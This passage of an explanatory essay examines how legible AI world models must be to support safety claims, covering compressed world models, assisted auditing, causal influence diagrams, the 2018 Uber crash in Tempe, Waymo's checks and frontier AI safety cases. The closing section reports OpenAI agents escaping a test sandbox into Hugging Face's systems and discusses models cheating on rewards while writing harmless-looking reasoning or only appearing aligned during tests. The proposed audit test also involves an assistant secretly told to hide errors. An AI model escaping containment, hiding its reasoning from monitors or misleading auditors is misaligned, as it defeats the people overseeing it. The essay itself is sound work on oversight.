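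If the coarse model used the worst case, as Ammann recommends for guarantees, the verifier would reject route B all day. Adding a property for the clinic's closing time would solve this, but each such addition makes the model bigger. Somebody also has to know that the clinic matters, which the coarse model doesn't show.

### AI in a vat

The smallest model that makes the right predictions may be impossible for people to read. "AI in a Vat", a 2025 paper by Fernando Rosas and his co-authors, studies how far designers can shrink a simulated world for testing an agent. The title refers to the thought experiment of a brain in a vat, in which a computer sends the brain such convincing signals that it can't tell it has no body. An agent affects its world only through its actions and learns about it only through its observations, so two simulated worlds are equivalent for the agent if the same actions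 lead to the same observations with the same probabilities.

One of their examples is a robot with a deck of cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. A model that tracked the position of every card would need 52! states, or about 8 × 10⁶⁷. But during the first pass through a shuffled deck, the chance of each colour depends only on how many red and black cards have already appeared. After ten red and four black cards, 16 of the remaining 38 are red, so the chance of red is about 0.42. Each count runs from 0 to 26, so 27 × 27 = 729 states are enough.

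In this example the smaller model is also much easier to understand, but that isn't always so. The usual way to shrink a model is to merge states that lead to the same predictions, but Rosas and his co-authors show that this doesn't always produce the smallest possible model. To reach the minimum, designers may have to allow negative probabilities.

Suppose the sides of a three-sided coin have "probabilities" of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.6. Someone who can't tell the second side from the third sees a fair coin. Someone who can't tell the first from the second sees a coin with chances of 0.4 and 0.6. Both are ordinary coins, but nobody could watch a side come up minus 10 percent of the time. A world model made of states like these sides can predict an agent's observations correctly, even though the states don't correspond to anything a person could observe.

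Designers can avoid this by using a model whose states represent what an ideal observer would believe, given everything seen so far. The counts of red and black cards are an example. Such a model may need more states than the minimum. But however differently two designers describe the same world, their models reduce to the same smallest version if they merge all the beliefs that lead to the same predictions.

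Inspectors might also want to run a model backwards from an injury to see what could have led to it. Rosas and his co-authors found that this is possible only for some models, depending on how actions affect the hidden states. Inspectors who want to do this may have to ask for it when engineers design the model.

These mathematical results concern the number of states rather than how well people understand them. They still give a reason to doubt Ruthenis's hope that compression alone will make a model readable, although he wants to minimise the length of a program instead of the number of states. Designers also have to be careful about what they count as an observation. The robot may not notice that someone has fallen over behind it, so a model that kept only what the robot can sense could leave out the fall.

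### Auditing with help from AI

The Safeguarded AI programme plans to use AI for much of this work. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan she published in May 2026 as the programme's director, Ammann expects AI agents to produce models and proofs far larger than people have produced so far. A small program can check the proofs, so people need to concentrate on auditing the specifications and the assumptions behind them.

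The plan calls for tools that find unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions and show them to an auditor. Other tools would direct people to the decisions that most need their judgement and record where each change came from. Ammann hopes a small team could then steer and audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents.

The programme also aims to store models and proofs as structured data instead of text. The software would recheck only what a change affects, and if two changes conflicted, it would identify the rule they broke. This could have helped with XCON, where thousands of rules changed every year. But the main users of this storage system would be AI agents, so people would still need a separate way to view its contents.

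The human studies give some reason to expect such tools to help. In the apartment experiment, a message about the unusual apartment removed the harm done by visible weights. In capture the flag, a program could search for a plan that obeys the rules and loses. Seeing that the rules allow one losing plan is much easier than considering every plan they permit. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of what a specification allows.

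But the message in the apartment experiment appeared only when an apartment really was unusual. A real assistant would sometimes miss things, and people who relied on its warnings might stop looking for themselves. As with the attacks on KataGo, finding no more problems is weak evidence that none remain, unless there is a proof or the search was exhaustive.

Suppose an assistant examines the 499,500 pairs in the hospital model and flags 1 percent of them for the auditor to check, which takes about 14 hours. To look for errors the assistant missed, the auditor also checks 3,000 of the other pairs at random, which takes just over eight hours, and finds none. At 95 percent confidence, the error rate among the more than 494,000 unflagged pairs could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, so nearly 500 errors could remain.

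Ammann writes that AI should be able to help without anyone having to trust it blindly, but she lists how much it can help as an open question, since this depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is. The division of labour also leaves people to check specifications, which participants in Siu and colleagues' experiments approved too readily. If machines check everything else perfectly, a mistake in the specification becomes the main way for a dangerous system to pass.

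### A test of assisted auditing

Researchers could test whether people can inspect large models by simulating hospitals with 50, 500 and 5,000 entities. They would know the true causes of every injury because they wrote the simulation. They would give auditors a world model and a safety specification for each hospital. Most of these pairs would contain 20 planted errors, including wrong numbers, missing arrows and harms the specification omits. A few would contain no errors, to show how often auditors raise false alarms.

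One group of auditors would work unaided, a second would have software for slicing and grouping, and a third would have both the software and an AI assistant. A fourth group would have an assistant that the researchers had secretly told to hide five of the errors. Everyone would get eight hours per hospital. The researchers would also have each assistant audit the hospitals by itself.

The auditors working alone would be the baseline. If they did about as well as the people who used a structured review to find faults in the Tug of War agent, they would find four or five of the 20 errors in the smallest hospital, and probably fewer in the larger ones. Assisted auditing would pass the test if people with an honest assistant found nearly all the errors even with 5,000 entities, and people with the dishonest one found most of the five errors it was hiding. If they missed those five, people could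 rely on an assisted audit only if they already had reason to trust the assistant.

The comparison with the assistants working alone also matters, because if people and an honest assistant together found no more errors than the assistant did by itself, the people would be contributing little to the audit. The researchers should also include some errors that engineers made by accident, because people who plant errors tend to choose ones they already know how to look for.

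## Which parts must be understood for which safety claims

An auditor who checked every connection in a hospital delivery robot's world model might establish that the model represents wet floors, but not that the robot slows down for them. Whether it slows down also depends on parts of the robot the auditor hasn't examined.

The table lists five safety claims a developer might make, the parts someone must understand to support each one, and the sense in which those parts must be legible.

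| Safety claim | Parts that matter | Kind of legibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent represents a given hazard | World model, and the sensors and networks that fill it in | Inspectable | Someone has to find the hazard in the model and confirm that it stands for the real thing |
| A proposed action stays within a risk limit | A world model (the agent's or a verifier's) and the safety specification | Model and specification inspectable, action checkable | The limit applies to the action's effects, whatever the agent's reasons |
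| The agent will not act harmfully in a stated range of situations | Everything that affects its choices, taken together, and a definition of harm | Definition inspectable, behaviour checkable | Only behaviour matters, but the check has to cover the whole range |
| The agent pursues a stated aim | Objective, value function and planner, or the policy if it is amortised | Inspectable | Many different aims can produce the same behaviour |
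| People can reconstruct the cause of an accident | A log of the world model's states, the planner and the policy | Log inspectable, other parts inspectable or at least predictable when rerun | A cause is something that would have changed the outcome if it had been different |

Verifying even the claim about hazards requires testing a variable as well as reading its label. If the robot's camera network sets the variable "wet floor" whenever a floor is shiny, the variable will be wrong about dry polished floors and dull wet ones. An inspector would have to wet some floors, polish others and check the variable's value on each.

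The claim about a range of situations can be checked without understanding the agent if a program can check every situation, as it can for a decision tree with 50,000 endpoints. When the range is too large for that, developers have to rely on tests, and KataGo's long unbroken record before anyone attacked it shows how much tests can miss. Reading the agent's parts can help developers choose better tests.

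The claim about aims is the most demanding because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, an agent's behaviour alone doesn't reveal its aims. Developers can often avoid making this claim, though. If a hospital has good evidence about how the robot behaves in every situation it will meet, the hospital has much less need to know the robot's aims. The aims matter more when nobody can list the situations in advance.

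### No other path from observation to action

A safety claim that rests on the agent's own world model also requires that the model people inspect is the one that drives the agent's choices, and that the agent has no other path from what it observes to what it does. Otherwise, an inspector could be reading an accurate description of the environment that plays no part in the agent's decisions.

The robot that slows down for lights instead of people violates this condition, because its policy detects the lights directly from the camera images. An amortised policy also violates it if it takes camera images as input and never uses the graph.

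The world model can also carry hidden information to the planner. Suppose the planner receives only the graph, which a neural network fills in from camera images. The graph records each person's position in metres to six decimal places, but only the first two matter for avoiding a collision. If engineers train the network and the planner together, the network could learn to use the last four decimals to encode whether the lights are on, and the planner could learn to respond to that signal. Every position in the graph would still be accurate to the centimetre, and a diagram of the robot's wiring would show no path around the graph. Engineers could prevent this by rounding the positions to two decimals or by training the network separately.

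If the condition fails, the readable part of an agent may have nothing to do with its decisions. But meeting the condition doesn't make those decisions sensible. The decision trees that played Pong met it and still based their moves on the wrong paddle.

A verifier that uses its own model doesn't need the agent to meet this condition, but it does need a guarantee that no command reaches the robot's motors without passing the check.

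### Editing the model

Engineers can test the condition by replaying the same sensor readings, changing one entry in the model's graph, and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes as the graph and planner imply it should. They should write down the expected change beforehand, since almost any change can look reasonable afterwards.

For the robot that minimises time plus 3,000 seconds times the chance of injury, route B scores 93. If the engineers set the chance of injury on route A to p, route A scores 60 + 3,000p, which equals 93 when p is 0.011. A robot that plans with the graph should take route A when p is below 0.011 and route B when p is above it. An amortised policy that ignores the graph will take the same route whatever p is.

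The same experiment can reveal a value that nobody could read. If the engineers know that the robot minimises time plus w times the chance of injury, but don't know w, they can lower p until the robot switches to route A. At that point

w = 30 / (p − 0.001)

A switch at 0.011 gives a w of 3,000, and a switch at 0.031 gives a w of 1,000. If repeating the test with different travel times gave different values of w, the robot would not be minimising that sum.

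Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define the kind of dependence that this test looks for. Let D(ε) be the agent's decision in circumstances ε, and let Dₓ(ε) be its decision in the same circumstances after someone sets the variable X to x. The policy responds to X if, for some x and some ε,

Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε)

Everitt and colleagues apply this to variables in the agent's surroundings, but it works just as well for an entry in the agent's model.

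If the robot's behaviour changes when engineers edit the graph, the robot uses the graph, but it may use other information too. It could slow down both for people in its graph and for lights in its camera images. The engineers therefore also have to hold every entry in the graph fixed and change the camera images, for example by turning off the lights. If the robot's behaviour changes, the images affect its decisions without going through the graph.

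The test has limits. An edit can create a contradiction, such as a person standing in a corridor with no foot traffic, and the robot's reaction may not be good evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. A sample of edits can also miss a path that the robot rarely uses, such as one used only during a fire alarm.

The Sokoban experiments, in which researchers rewrote a network's plan, closely resemble this test. A graph with named entries should be easier to edit correctly, but people would still have to check whether the robot acted on the edited graph.

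### Adding decisions and utilities to the graph

A causal influence diagram adds an agent's choices and objectives to an ordinary causal graph. Everitt and colleagues divide its nodes into three kinds. Structure nodes are ordinary variables, such as foot traffic. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, and arrows into them show what the agent can observe when choosing. Utility nodes are the quantities the agent tries to maximise, and no arrows lead out of them.

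Suppose the delivery robot can either glide or lurch down a corridor. People step aside 30 percent of the time if it glides and 90 percent of the time if it lurches. The trip takes 80 seconds if they step aside and 100 if they don't. As a causal graph, this is

movement → people step aside → trip time

The graph doesn't show whether the robot has a reason to make people move. It would be equally accurate if the robot wanted to save time, wanted to leave people undisturbed, or wanted nothing.

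Now mark "movement" as the decision and add a utility node equal to minus the trip time:

movement → people step aside → trip time → utility

The expected trip time is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 100 = 94 seconds if the robot glides and 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 100 = 82 seconds if it lurches, so the best policy is to lurch. If the robot lurched but people reacted as they do to a gliding robot, the expected time would still be 94 seconds, so the whole gain comes from making people step aside.

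An agent has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on a variable when influencing that variable is a way to increase its utility. They prove that, in a diagram with one decision, such an incentive is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility node. The absence of a path therefore rules out the incentive whatever the probabilities and utilities are, but a path doesn't guarantee the incentive, because effects can cancel out.

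Engineers can remove the incentive without changing the corridor. They could score each trip by the time it would have taken in an empty corridor, calculated from the route's length and the speed the robot chose. People would still react to a lurch the same way, but their reaction would no longer affect the utility node.

Everitt and colleagues make a similar change to a system that recommends posts to a user. If its reward is the number of clicks, it has an incentive to change the user's opinions, perhaps because emotional people click more predictably. They suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The fix works only if that model doesn't reflect the effects of earlier posts.

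Removing an agent's incentive to influence something doesn't prevent every harm, because its policy can still influence that thing as a side effect. If lurching saved battery power and the engineers rewarded saving power, the robot would lurch and frighten people even with no incentive to frighten them.

The diagrams also show which variables an agent has a reason to respond to. In another of the paper's examples, a university uses an algorithm to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their grades, so the best predictor will respond to race without observing it. Responding to gender, which it observes, would not improve its predictions, because gender carries no information about grades in this example. An inspector who only checked whether race was an input would wrongly conclude that the predictor doesn't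 respond to it.

Influence diagrams make part of the claim about aims much easier to assess, because they show what the stated objective rewards. But they describe an agent that chooses optimally for the utility in the diagram. A robot trained to save time may have learned to follow lights instead, and the diagram wouldn't show the difference. Everitt and colleagues also warn that the method requires people to know the causal relationships, can't compare the strength of different incentives, and works poorly when those relationships change over time.

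### The crash in Tempe

Automated cars give a clear example of the difference between knowing what a machine detected and knowing why it acted. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if needed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, could reconstruct almost moment by moment how the car's system represented her. The table is a shortened version of the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

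| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
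| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car had detected an object where the woman was for more than four seconds before it recognised an emergency. Its list of objects misclassified her, but its prediction rules caused much of the failure. Whenever the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

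Because of these rules, the car lost its chance to stop in time. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, within Uber's own limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had about 22 metres left and needed about 40 to stop.

Other rules determined what the car did next. When avoiding a collision required braking beyond those limits, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the employee time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. If braking within the limits still couldn't prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, but would not brake hard just to reduce the severity of the impact. So the car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact and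 was still travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

An inspector could have read a perfect account of the car's world model without learning about the one-second delay, because the delay was part of how the car turned predictions into actions. To explain the crash, investigators needed the log, the rules for prediction and the rules for braking.

They also needed to know what would have happened under different conditions. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the system might have avoided her in fewer cases in reality. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake hard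 even when it couldn't avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Uber's engineers had written all of these rules and could have read them before the crash. Uber's cars had also driven that route about 50,000 times, but neither fact prevented Herzberg's death. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. Readable rules made the crash much easier to explain, but they could have prevented it only if someone had worked out their consequences and acted on them.

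If a single neural network had turned sensor readings directly into steering and braking, investigators could still have replayed the readings and varied them. They might have found that the car would have braked for a pedestrian without a bicycle. But they could not have pointed to a one-second rule, and Uber could not have corrected the car's behavior by changing a few lines of code.

### Waymo's structured outputs

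Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has kept some readable structure in its cars while moving more of the driving into large neural networks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a central model that produces both structured outputs (objects, their attributes and the layout of the road) and embeddings, which are learned codes that people can't read directly. Waymo uses the structured outputs to validate the car's decisions as it drives, to run simulations, and to score driving during training.

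But the structured outputs only supplement the embeddings, which also pass between the model's components and which Waymo values because they carry more information. So the system doesn't appear to meet the condition that there is no other path. If a list of objects shows a cyclist on the left, the car may be responding to that entry, to something in the embeddings, or to both. Engineers could test whether the car uses the entry by deleting it, leaving the embeddings unchanged, and checking whether the planned trajectory changes.

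This matters less for how Waymo uses the structure. A separate layer in the car checks each path the driving model proposes, which supports the claim that an action stays within a limit. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo argues that people can't build trust with a black box, and says the layer compares each path with physical limits and traffic laws.

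However, Waymo says this layer also uses AI, including reinforcement learning. A person who can read a speed limit may not be able to read the layer's judgement that a path risks a collision. The layer may also be less independent than it sounds, because in the 2025 account the same central model generates both the car's possible paths and signals for validating them. If that model failed to detect a pedestrian, both the proposed path and the check on it could be wrong. Waymo's two accounts don't explain how much information the path generation and the check share.

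In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks because even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Its strongest safety evidence is its crash record, in which it reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. That evidence concerns how the cars behave where they already operate, and it would be just as strong if nobody could understand the software's internal workings.

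### What safety cases for frontier AI rest on

Developers of the most capable AI systems have begun to write safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Other industries where failures can kill people have used them for much longer. In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of possible safety cases for AI. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and hoped instead for a clear argument that people could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

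In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning of its models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because new capabilities add complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

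The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines' three main kinds of safeguard. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep them inside secure test environments called sandboxes, and monitor them live with a system that can pause a run automatically. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did.

None of these safeguards requires anyone to read a world model inside the AI. Like a cap on the robot's speed, a sandbox limits what an agent can do, whatever the agent predicts or wants. But a sandbox can fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes from this incident that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. By then OpenAI had introduced safety cases,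 and it favoured training frontier models without live internet access. It also had its strongest models try to escape, to test the barriers.

Monitoring depends more on legibility, but monitors read the model's actions and written reasoning. The condition about other paths applies here too, since a language model's decision may not depend on what it writes. OpenAI's guidelines are meant to keep the reasoning informative by hiding it from the automated graders that assign rewards. If the graders could see it, training might teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating.

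OpenAI has since proposed making this kind of legibility a condition for building more capable systems. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants the criteria for passing a first capability threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow.

The unalterable records support the claim that people can reconstruct an accident, because they can show what an agent read, wrote and did. The car's log did the same for the Uber crash in Tempe. But investigators of that crash could also consult written rules for braking, and a language model has no equivalent. Investigators would have to rerun the model many times with small changes and infer what had led to its decision.

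Claims about a model's aims are the hardest for OpenAI to support. The company requires evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but a model that aimed only to look good during tests could produce the same evidence. OpenAI accepts that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training. When it later gives the model broader access, the sandbox restricts the model less, and OpenAI expects alignment and controls on the wider system to matter more.
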